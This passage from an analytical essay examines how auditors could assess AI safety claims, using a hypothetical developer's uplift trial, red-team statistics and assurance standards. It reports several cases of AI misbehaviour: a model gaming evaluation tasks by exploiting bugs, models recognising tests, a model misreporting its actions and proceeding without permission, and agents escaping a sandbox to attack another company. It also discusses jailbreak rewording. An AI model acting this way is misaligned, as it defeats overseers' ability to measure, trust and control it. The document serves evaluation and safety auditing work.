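The auditor then marks each assumption as best-estimate or hypothetical. Larkfield blocked AI websites for the internet-only group and expects that this worked, so "they used no AI" is a best-estimate assumption. For the safeguards, Larkfield assumes that real attackers are no more patient than its hired testers, who stop when their contract hours run out. Nobody at the company believes this is true of every attacker, so the assumption is hypothetical. Larkfield therefore has to state in the claim that the safeguards hold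 against people who spend no more hours than the testers did. The auditor also has to consider whether the assumption would mislead the public.

Developers have a reason to call an assumption a best estimate when it isn't one. Larkfield might call "no new tool will push R to 2" a best estimate even though its product plan gives the model a better search tool in the third month. The auditor would find this by reading the plan, and would then ask why the people who wrote the safety claim didn't know about the tool or, if they did, why they called the assumption a best estimate.

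### Tracing an assumption to its source

For each assumption, the auditor asks whether it came from a measurement, someone else's study, an expert's judgment or a guess, since this often isn't clear from the final document. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives an example from METR's review of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In informal Slack polls, staff had estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

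The auditor also asks what data the company left out. In the system card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that its overall progress had sped up to 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR's estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic had assumed that its released models were a good guide to its progress, which wasn't necessarily careless.

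#### Elicitation and the threat model

At Larkfield, the assumption about elicitation matters most. The auditor would ask for the volunteers' chat logs, the hours each one spent, and the tools and training they had, then compare these with the threat model, the company's description of who might misuse the model and how. If the logs show much less effort than the threat model describes, the volunteers did not represent the people Larkfield is worried about.

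A developer that tests its newest model with weak prompts could report a lower score than an outsider gets from the previous version. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academics report AI capabilities, cites 2024 work by METR on tasks that models carry out with tools. For some of those tasks, changing the elicitation made a much larger difference than changing the model version.

Developers do address elicitation in their frameworks, but often without the detail an auditor needs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one framework that lists elicitation techniques such as fine-tuning (further training on the ability in question) and connecting the model to tools. The framework also links the effort spent on elicitation to the resources real attackers would have. The graders gave it 75% on this item because they wanted to know what resources the developer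 assumed attackers had and how much computing power it had spent on fine-tuning. An auditor would need the same information to tell whether the testers tried as hard as attackers would.

#### A study that supports less than it seems to

Suppose Larkfield also supports its claim with published research, writing that "the largest trial to date found that AI models do not significantly help novices in the laboratory". This refers to a real trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks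 that together model the laboratory work of producing a virus.

The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 did (5.2%), and of the 76 without, 5 did (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, so the models didn't appear to help, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. An auditor applying Larkfield's line of 2 could not rule out that the models had crossed it.

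The interval is wide because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. An auditor would give this estimate some weight, but less than a measure fixed in advance, because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

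The volunteers may also have got less out of the models than others would. They had four hours of training in using them, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more did no better on the cell culture task. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The models are also now more than a year old. Larkfield can fairly conclude only that lightly trained people using mid-2025 models probably got modest help with tasks like these, which is much less than its sentence implied.

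The trial is more useful to Larkfield's auditor as a model of good record-keeping. An independent statistician assigned the volunteers to groups, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group they came from. The researchers counted people who dropped out as failures. Four people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI, and the researchers checked that removing them changed none of the conclusions. They changed the pass mark for one task after the study ended but before anyone knew the results by group, and they disclosed the change. If Larkfield had changed its pass mark without recording when, the auditor couldn't tell whether it had done so to lower R.

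### Redoing the calculation

The arithmetic behind R takes a few minutes to check. The auditor would also calculate how far chance alone could have moved it. The usual method works with the logarithm of R, whose standard error is

√(1/18 − 1/75 + 1/11 − 1/75) = 0.346.

The 95% interval runs from 1.64 ÷ e^(1.96 × 0.346) to 1.64 × e^(1.96 × 0.346), which is 0.83 to 3.2. If Larkfield repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio. Larkfield's estimate is below 2, but the interval extends far above 2. The trial is therefore consistent with a model that makes no difference to a novice's chances and with one that triples them.

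The calculation assumes that Larkfield assigned people at random and that the volunteers succeeded or failed independently of each other. If the people with the model had shared tips, 75 volunteers would provide less information than the formula assumes. The interval accounts only for chance, not for weak prompting or differences between the test task and the dangerous one, so the real uncertainty is larger. A bigger trial would narrow the interval but wouldn't fix weak prompting. If both success rates stayed the same, Larkfield would need about 860 people in each group, more than eleven times as many as it had, to bring the top of the interval down to 2.

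#### Three hundred failed attempts

For the safeguards, the auditor wants to know how high the true success rate could be when testers have had no success. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099,

or just under 1%. A higher rate than that would probably have produced at least one success. This is a 95% upper bound, and the true rate might be much lower. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same arithmetic from the other direction: a tester needs 299 clean attempts to keep the risk of wrongly passing a system with a 1% failure rate below 5%.

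If outsiders then make 1,000 attempts, a 1% success rate means about 10 people get help that the safeguards should have blocked. Larkfield meets its criterion even though its evidence allows for this. If the true rate were instead one in a thousand, 1,000 outside attempts would produce one success on average. The testers would still have had a 74% chance of seeing no successes, so 300 attempts can't reliably distinguish that system from a perfect one.

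The bound depends on three assumptions, one of which is that the attempts are independent. If the testers had ten ideas and tried thirty wordings of each, and all the wordings of an idea fail for the same reason, they have effectively made only ten attempts. Ten failed attempts give an upper bound of about 26%. The auditor would therefore read the log and count the distinct ideas instead of the lines.

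The calculation also assumes that outsiders' attempts will resemble the testers'. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that rewording a harmful request can get past a model's safety training, so one kind of wording that wasn't tested could matter more than hundreds of tested ones. The last assumption is about what counts as a success. If Larkfield scored one partly useful answer as a failure but the auditor would have scored it as a success, there is one success in 300, and the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, above the company's limit.

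The auditor should also ask what happened before the first attempt. Perhaps the testers got through twice in an earlier round, and Larkfield fixed both holes before the 300 attempts began. The clean result would still apply to the repaired system, but Larkfield should disclose that the testers had recently found two holes.

Kaur shows that clean test runs quickly become weaker evidence as the harm becomes rarer. A clean run of 520 attempts is only about 1.3 times as likely from a model that fails once in 2,000 attempts as from one that fails once in 1,000, so it hardly changes the odds. Below a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean attempts would not shift the odds by a factor of two. Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms, developers should stop asking for larger question sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

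Skilled testers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of questions. In Kaur's illustration, a testing campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a weak system and 10% of the time against a strong one. The campaign is compared with a question set that the weak system fails once in 1,000 tries and the strong one half as often. One unsuccessful campaign is about as much evidence that a system is strong as 4,400 attempts from the question set without a failure. But a campaign that would break weak and strong systems equally often provides no evidence about whether a system is weak or strong. An auditor told that testers often succeed against other models would want to know whether any of those models was well protected.

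#### One test, three answers

A result can depend on a choice that few readers would notice, even when the arithmetic is right. METR (2026) encountered this in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbade.

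METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

Each way of scoring a cheating attempt involves an assumption about what the model could have done. If METR counts the attempt as a failure, it assumes the model couldn't have finished the task honestly, though the model may have found the shortcut easier. Counting it as a success assumes that a model that gets around the test could also do the work. Leaving it out assumes the remaining tasks are typical, but leaving out cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

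METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An auditor would then have to check those sources too, asking how OpenAI produced the scores and how well the trend has predicted new models. If a developer had published only the 11.3-hour figure, a careful recalculation would have confirmed it. The auditor would have found the problem only by asking how the developer had scored the cheating and then trying the alternatives.

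### Checking that the assumptions agree

An assumption can be defensible on its own but conflict with another in the same claim. The AUASB has auditors of financial forecasts check that a shared figure, such as an interest rate, is the same throughout the forecast. The closest equivalent in a safety claim is the attacker, whose skill, patience and budget affect nearly every number.

Larkfield could easily make the wrong assumptions about how long and how often an attacker will try. Its trial volunteers work for a few days, and it reports the safeguards' success rate per attempt, as if each attacker tried once. Neither assumption fits a determined novice. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Larkfield may answer that it would ban the account long before the hundredth attempt. It would then have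 to show that it detects such accounts in time and that the person can't open another one.

If the model's refusals were on during the trial, some volunteers will have met one and given up, so the 1.64 reflects the model and its refusals together. Larkfield can't then argue both that the model is weak and that the safeguards would stop anyone who got further, because that would count the refusals twice. Anyone who found a way around the refusals would get more help from the model than the volunteers did. Hong and colleagues avoided part of this problem by running their trial with the models' safety classifiers off.

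The AUASB also asks whether a company can do what it assumes it will do. Suppose Larkfield says that staff review every alert about possible misuse within a day. If the system raises 500 alerts a day and each takes five minutes, the work comes to almost 42 hours a day. Two reviewers could not do that much, so the auditor can tell that the assumption is wrong without examining any alerts. This kind of check takes little effort and can find definite errors even in the part of a claim that concerns the future.

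### Finding where the conclusion flips

In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor changes one assumption at a time and observes how the result changes. For a claim about a threshold, the useful number is how far an assumption can change before the claim becomes false. For Larkfield, these numbers are as follows.

| Assumption | Larkfield's figure | The claim fails at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successes with the model | 18 of 75 | 22 of 75 |
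| Successes with the internet only | 11 of 75 | 9 of 75 |
| Gain in R from better elicitation | None | 22% |
| Growth in R over the six months | None | About 3.4% a month |
| Successful attacks in the tests | 0 of 300 | 1 of 300 |
| Independent attempts in the tests | 300 | 298 |

The 22% comes from dividing the threshold by the estimate (2 ÷ 1.64 = 1.22). If later users succeed with the model 22% more often than Larkfield's volunteers did, and the internet-only rate doesn't change, R reaches 2. In the trial, that would have taken four more successes out of 75. The claim would also have failed if two fewer people had succeeded in the internet group, which didn't use the model.

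The margin looks even smaller when assumptions fail together. Suppose better prompts add 12% to the successes with the model, and one person who succeeded in the internet group had used AI and would have failed without it. Together, these changes raise R to (18 × 1.12) ÷ 10 = 2.02, which is over the line. Either change alone would have left Larkfield below it, so an auditor who varied the assumptions only one at a time would have passed both.

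Nobody can say in advance whether better elicitation will add 22%. But the errors are likely to understate the model's effect, because better prompts and tools raise the success rate of people who use the model and do nothing for people who don't. Larkfield can't count on its errors partly cancelling, as they may in a financial forecast when a company guesses too high on one item and too low on another. The work that *Frontier Lag* cites also suggests that 22% is not a large amount for better elicitation to add, although that work concerned different tasks and older models.

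R can also rise more gradually after release, even if Larkfield never updates the model, because users will keep learning and outsiders will build software around it. If their progress raised R by 3.4% a month, it would reach 2 at the end of the six months. The auditor can compare that rate with how R changed for Larkfield's previous model in the months after its release, if the company ever measured it again. If it didn't, the auditor should report that there is no evidence for the assumption of no growth. A three-month claim would need less support, because R would have to grow by almost 7% a month to reach 2 in that time.

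The auditor can use the table to decide where to spend their time. They would probably want an outside team to repeat part of the trial with better-trained volunteers, and a different group of testers to attack the safeguards using their own ideas. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating tests when a model falls narrowly below a threshold. At Larkfield, the safeguard result is so close to the limit that the auditor would ask for more attempts in any case.

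### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The AUASB tells auditors at three separate points in its procedures to compare a company's earlier forecasts with its actual results. AI developers rarely make this comparison easy, because they seldom specify what would make a safety claim wrong. The available evidence suggests errors of 22% are ordinary.

The most direct test comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply. They counted how often the model misbehaved in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving the user about what it had done, and used those counts as their predictions for GPT-5.4. They fixed the predictions before looking at the figures from real use, though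 they had updated their method after the model's release. They also applied the method retrospectively to three earlier releases.

When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time on the same categories, which is close to chance. The method's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Its largest error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

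An auditor could ask any developer with a large user base to do this, but the method has limits for a claim like Larkfield's. The conversations came from ordinary users, and people trying to misuse a model behave differently. Williams and colleagues also point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. These limits apply most strongly to the harms that safety frameworks address.

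They also found a reason why the usual tests predict so poorly. They gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For every kind of traditional test, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It classified only about 5% of real conversations as tests. The model could therefore behave differently when it recognizes a test, though this result doesn't prove that it does. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple check used on another model, which compares how often the model mentions being tested during evaluations and in real use. The report adds that a model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it, so an auditor can use the check to find a problem but not to rule one out.

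Tests also predict poorly when they cover only work that is easy to mark. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One of the more open-ended tasks METR added required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A developer that measured only coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, would have overestimated its model's skill at that kind of research.

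People who predict the effects of AI make mistakes in both directions. Before the biology trial, Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate panel of experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. If the panel had been right, about 21 of the 77 people with AI models would have succeeded, but only 4 did. The panel's forecasts also imply that AI multiplies the success rate by 2.25 (27 ÷ 12), which is within the trial's interval for that ratio. The panel clearly underestimated how hard the tasks were, but the trial doesn't show whether it was also wrong about how much AI helps.

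Some forecasts of the speed of AI research were too low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, whereas METR later estimated about 1.9 times at Anthropic. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that other forecasts were far too high. He compares projections based on METR's time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than the projections implied. Both can be right, because one is about how fast test scores are rising and the other is about how well those scores carry over to daily work. Before using either as evidence, an auditor has to decide which of these questions the developer's claim is about.

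METR has shown how a developer could make such predictions easier to check. After evaluating GPT-5, it predicted that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and escape control. When it later evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it checked whether the conditions behind that prediction still held. It found no change relevant to those risks in the model's architecture, training incentives or access to tools, and the model's time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes was on trend. This check was more informative than the absence of a disaster would have been, because any of the conditions could have failed without anyone getting hurt.

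Larkfield has made two predictions of this kind about earlier models. Outsiders later measured an R 15% above the first prediction and 25% above the second. A miss like the first would raise the present estimate from 1.64 to 1.88, and Larkfield would still be below the line. A miss like the second would raise it to 2.05. Two misses are too few to calculate a reliable correction, but both favored the company. The auditor would ask what Larkfield changed in its method after the second miss.

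## How much assurance each part of a claim can bear

Larkfield's auditor has a file on each assumption behind the safety claim and must decide how much assurance to give on each one. If the claim were a financial forecast, the auditor could normally give only limited assurance on the assumptions under the international and Australian standards, but could give a positive opinion under the American one. Accountants did not write these standards with AI models in mind, so the auditor has to consider the reasons behind them.

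### The case for a ceiling

The argument for stopping at limited assurance is that auditors can't gather enough good evidence to give a positive opinion on an assumption about the future, however long they work. The evidence for such an assumption is itself mostly about the future, and therefore speculative. IFAC reasons roughly this way, though it allows exceptions.

Most of the dispute concerns the second step. Larkfield, for example, assumes that no new tool will push R to 2 within six months. The auditor can read the product plan, interview the engineers and find out how quickly outsiders built tools for the previous model. All of that evidence concerns the past or the present. To apply it to the next six months, the auditor has to assume that outsiders will carry on much as before, and no document can confirm that.

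Another reason for caution, which IFAC doesn't give, is that an auditor's mistakes about forecasts are harder to detect than mistakes about past accounts. Someone can recount the stock in last year's accounts, but an auditor who misjudges the basis for a forecast can blame events if it fails, and will look right if it succeeds by luck. Auditors could therefore be overconfident for years without anyone, including themselves, noticing.

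### The case against it

The three-step argument works only if the auditor is vouching that the forecast will come true. In the American report, the auditor's opinion is that, on the day of signing, the assumptions provide a reasonable basis for the forecast. That depends on what the company knew by then, what it had tested and how it reasoned from the results. An auditor can examine all of this, much as a court can decide whether someone drove carefully even if nobody was hurt.

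Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a weather forecaster to make a similar distinction. Suppose a forecaster predicts sun tomorrow, and one in 20 of their past sunny forecasts was wrong. If the past is a fair guide, the forecaster can claim to be 95% confident. The 95% describes how well the forecaster's method works, not tomorrow's weather. An auditor could check the records and report positively that 19 in 20 sunny forecasts came true, while giving no assurance about tomorrow.

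Financial auditors can give a positive opinion even when some of the evidence is speculative. A PCAOB standard includes a specimen report for a hospital that wants to sell $25 million of bonds, mainly to pay for a new 50-bed wing. The five-year forecast depends on a building that doesn't exist yet, but the standard allows a positive opinion on the forecast's assumptions. Auditors also give reasonable assurance on banks' financial statements, which include estimates of loans that will go bad.

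The ceiling also makes two different situations look the same to users. In most engagements, an auditor gives limited assurance because they did less work. Under IFAC's forecast standard, an auditor may have to use negative wording even after doing everything possible, because there was too little evidence. Both auditors write that "nothing has come to our attention". Users can ask for more work if the auditor did little, but if the evidence ran out, they should ask the developer for a narrower claim or a wider safety margin, because more work won't help.

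Negative wording isn't always more honest either. If nobody could gather evidence against an assumption, the statement "nothing has come to our attention" is bound to be true, and users learn nothing from it.

So the ceiling doesn't hold as a general rule. An auditor can honestly give a positive opinion on an assumption when there is enough evidence to call it reasonable, as there often is for a hospital wing.

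### Whether more assurance improves forecasts

Higher assurance costs more, so it matters whether it produces better forecasts. Canada has tried both levels on the profit forecasts in company prospectuses. Public accountants only reviewed these forecasts until 1989, when a new regulation required them to conduct audits.

Managers who are selling shares have a reason to make optimistic forecasts, and in theory an auditor would restrain them. Regulators also hoped that auditing would make the forecasts more accurate. *Bias and Accuracy of Management Earnings Forecasts* (McConomy, 1998) tested the two ideas separately on Canadian companies going public.

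It makes sense to separate optimism from accuracy, because an auditor has much more influence over the first. If Larkfield's managers had assumed that 97% of customers would renew, after three years of renewal rates around 90%, the auditor would have objected. But if a recession halves the number of new customers, the forecast will be wrong however well the auditor did the job. The same probably applies to safety predictions. Both of Larkfield's earlier predictions of R were too low, which suited the company. An auditor could reasonably hope to correct that kind of bias, but nobody should expect one to foresee a new jailbreak.

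Any result from a before-and-after comparison like Canada's could partly reflect changes in the economy and in the mix of companies going public. *Auditor Quality and the Accuracy of Management Earnings Forecasts* (Clarkson, 2000) compared the review period with the audit period and controlled for how risky each business was. The problem would be worse with AI, because a developer's models, tests and users can all change within a year.

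Stricter auditing can make forecasts look worse. *Audit quality and attributes of management earnings forecasts* reports that clients of the five largest audit firms issued less precise forecasts, with larger errors and a downward bias. The study concerns the quality of a company's auditor, not the level of assurance on the forecast itself. A plausible explanation is that strict auditors stop managers from nudging reported profit towards the figure they forecast, which leaves the forecast error visible.

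A developer could do something similar without falsifying anything. Suppose Larkfield predicts that R will be 1.64 and later measures it again with the same poorly trained volunteers. The second result will probably be close to the first, so the prediction will look accurate. An auditor who wants to learn from past predictions therefore needs someone else to make the later measurement. Strict auditing might also lead developers to make vaguer claims. Overestimating a model's danger does less harm than underestimating it, but a claim that means almost nothing is useless.

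### What frontier AI lacks

Auditors can give credible positive opinions on forecasts and estimates because they can usually draw on comparable history, agreed criteria and a track record, and because conditions are fairly stable. Most claims about frontier models have little of any of these.

A hospital's auditor can see how full the wards were in past years and what happened when nearby hospitals expanded. IFAC asks auditors to check a company's assumptions against its past accounts, and to consider how their work is affected if the company is a start-up. A developer with a new model resembles a start-up in having little history to check against. The history is longest for common misbehaviour, which OpenAI could predict from many real conversations. There is no history for the mass-casualty events that safety frameworks exist to prevent.

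Some other branches of engineering have agreed criteria for how much assurance work each level of risk requires, such as ISO 26262 for electronics in cars and DO-178C for aircraft software. In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues pointed out that frontier AI had no such standard, so developers decided for themselves how much was enough. This is still the case. In October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out the practices it considered most urgent. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". OpenAI has called for international standards because they "can create shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027.

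Developers keep changing their rules. eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI considered its safety rulebook outdated and was rewriting it (*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

An auditor needs suitable criteria even for limited assurance, so the lack of them is a problem at both levels. Accountants can draw on guidelines and decades of practice to judge whether a sales forecast has a "reasonable basis", but nobody has settled how many hours of prompting give a reasonable basis for claiming that testers brought out a model's full capabilities. Larkfield's auditor would have to get the company to write down criteria before the work starts, such as a minimum number of hours and a list of techniques.

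A track record would show how often the assumptions an auditor called reasonable turned out to be true. The weather forecaster can claim 95% confidence only after making many forecasts that people could check. Larkfield has made two such predictions, and auditors of safety claims have made too few for anyone to score. If one of these auditors claimed to be 95% sure, nobody could tell whether the right figure was 95% or 70%.

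Conditions also change faster for AI developers than for a bank, which doesn't replace all its borrowers within a month. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and pressed on with tasks without asking the user for permission. The cancellation came less than a month after the predecessor's release. In early September, an auditor might have found it reasonable to assume that the next version would behave at least as well.

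Some claims meet the conditions. Suppose Larkfield claims that its filters will block at least 98% of attempts to get ordinary forbidden content, such as instructions for shoplifting, over the next four weeks, on a model that it won't update. Thousands of people try this every day, so there is plenty of past data. The criterion is a count, the period is short, and the auditor can check last month's prediction against last month's logs. An auditor could honestly give a positive opinion on those assumptions. Claims about weapons and loss of control, which matter most in safety frameworks, are the furthest from meeting the conditions. At present, an auditor can honestly give at most limited assurance on their assumptions, and some claims won't support even that.

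### What testing can show

More testing can't always replace uncertain assumptions. Software that flies aircraft may have to fail less than once in a billion hours, and Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing can't establish reliability at that level. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so a test of that length would take 114 years even if spread over a thousand computers.

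Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They gave a rule of thumb for someone who starts out knowing nothing about a system's reliability. If it has run for some time without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

The rule is easy to derive for Larkfield's safeguards, which withstood 300 test attacks. Suppose the auditor begins by treating every possible success rate for an attack, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. After n attacks without a success, the chance that the next m will all fail as well is

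(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If 300 attacks have all failed, the chance that the next 300 will also all fail is 301/601, or 50%, assuming a uniform prior on the success rate. For the next 1,000, it is 301/1,301, or 23%. The same 300 failures support the claim that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed, but leave about a three in four chance that at least one of the next thousand will.

The starting point is harsh, because the auditor knows Larkfield built the safeguards to work. Good evidence about their design could justify a more favourable starting point, but the extra confidence would then come from that evidence, so the auditor would have to examine it too.

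For rare harms, the number of attempts needed becomes impractical. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, testers would need about three million attempts without a success. At ten minutes each, that is roughly 250 years of full-time work for one person. Automated attackers would be much faster, but the auditor would then have to ask whether they attack as people do.

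Developers often answer that they don't depend on any single safeguard. David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, wants the industry to have "layers of redundancy", as nuclear power plants do (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model, during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxes alone.

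Layering safeguards helps, but an auditor can't just multiply their failure rates to get a combined rate. Suppose Larkfield has refusals, filters and account monitoring, and each misses one dangerous request in 20. Together they would miss only one in 8,000 if they failed independently, but far more if the same unusual wording gets past all three. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with aircraft that run several separately written programs as a precaution, where failures are so rare that engineers can't confirm by experiment that the programs fail independently. Larkfield's auditor would have to test the layers together, and would need about 24,000 dangerous requests without one getting through to support the figure of one in 8,000.

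### Confidence in a whole safety case

Testing alone isn't enough to support the claim, so engineers combine it with other evidence in a structured argument called a safety case. The auditor then has to work out how doubts about parts of that argument affect the conclusion.

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate this with Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound and look for "defeaters", reasons why a step might be wrong. They have to refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to address it, or openly accept the remaining doubt. They do all this before they estimate how likely each basic claim is to be true and combine the estimates.

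Barrett and colleagues use the example of a developer's claim that if its model enables a new kind of cyberattack, the company will notice and take the model offline within seven days. The claim depends on monitoring that detects the attack within one day, a revision of the safety case within five more, and a shutdown within one day after that. Four further claims justify the steps between the evidence and the conclusion, which makes seven parts. Using illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main claims, they calculated the conclusion's probability as about 20% by one method and zero by the other.

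They then asked what it would take to be 95% confident. If the seven parts are independent and equally likely to be true, each needs a probability p such that

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.993.

The more cautious method adds up the doubts about each claim instead, so that 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, and gives almost the same answer. Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% would be extremely hard to reach for any of these claims, and the example is only a fragment of a much larger safety case.

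If an auditor is 95% sure of each of seven independent parts of a claim, they should be only 70% sure (0.95⁷) of the whole claim. If the parts aren't independent, the figure could be as low as 65%, or as high as 95% if the errors always occur together. An auditor could therefore honestly give a positive opinion on every part of a claim without being justified in giving one on the whole claim.

These percentages warrant some scepticism. The method treats every part as essential, so a thorough safety case with 40 small steps scores worse than a careless one with five large steps. Barrett and colleagues note that two separate lines of evidence for the same claim could raise confidence, and that their three main claims aren't independent, since the same team and budget may be behind all three. They report that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such figures mainly for less critical systems and advise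 caution about the absolute numbers. An auditor would probably get more from using the calculation to find the weakest part than from publishing the result.

Reviewers also ran into a circular problem. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer relies on monitoring to catch them. If the monitoring is in doubt, reviewers have to estimate the harm from a missed attack, but they can't because nobody knows what the attack would be.

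A developer can be more confident in a weaker claim. At Larkfield, the top of the 95% interval for R is 3.2. If better-informed users pushed it up by 25%, as happened with the company's last prediction, R would be about 4. The auditor could be fairly confident in a claim that R is below 4, but Larkfield's framework requires stronger safeguards at 2, so the claim would not help decide whether the company needs them.

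OpenAI has begun to write safety cases for training. On September 28, 2026, the company called for structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines don't cover deployment inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

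The procedure is more useful to an auditor than the ambition. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone outside the training team writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the safety case and independently estimating the risk. The team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to verify the claims in the document, and the company needs a plan to pause training if a new problem might invalidate the case. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

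An auditor could establish with reasonable assurance whether the dissent report existed before the run continued, whether the team answered it, and whether training stopped when it should have. They would be much less sure that the safety case is right. A good dissent report would still help by giving the auditor a list of doubts to start from, and outsiders may raise others. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review whose reviewers found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system, partly because they weren't inclined to confirm that it was safe.

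### A level for each part

An auditor who gives one level of assurance for a whole safety claim will give either too much assurance on the weak parts or too little on the strong ones. Larkfield's auditor should set a level for each part, starting from the highest level that part could bear if the evidence were good.

The auditor can give reasonable assurance on the facts and the arithmetic by confirming the volunteers' results, and the value of R and its interval that follow from them. The same work shows that Larkfield's conclusion doesn't follow from its data, so the auditor can say positively that the trial doesn't establish that R is below 2.

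Some assumptions have better support than others. Larkfield assumes that the internet-only volunteers didn't use AI. If network records show that the company blocked AI sites and staff watched the sessions, the auditor could give reasonable assurance that this assumption has a sound basis. Larkfield also assumes that the volunteers got as much out of the model as a determined novice would. The auditor could give at most limited assurance on this, because nobody has measured what determined novices achieve.

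On the present evidence, Larkfield wouldn't get even limited assurance. A gain of 22% from better elicitation would push R to 2, and the company's last prediction turned out 25% too low. The auditor therefore can't write that nothing has come to their attention that casts doubt on the claim.

Restricting the claim to people like the volunteers would remove that assumption, but the trial would still be too small to show that R is below 2.

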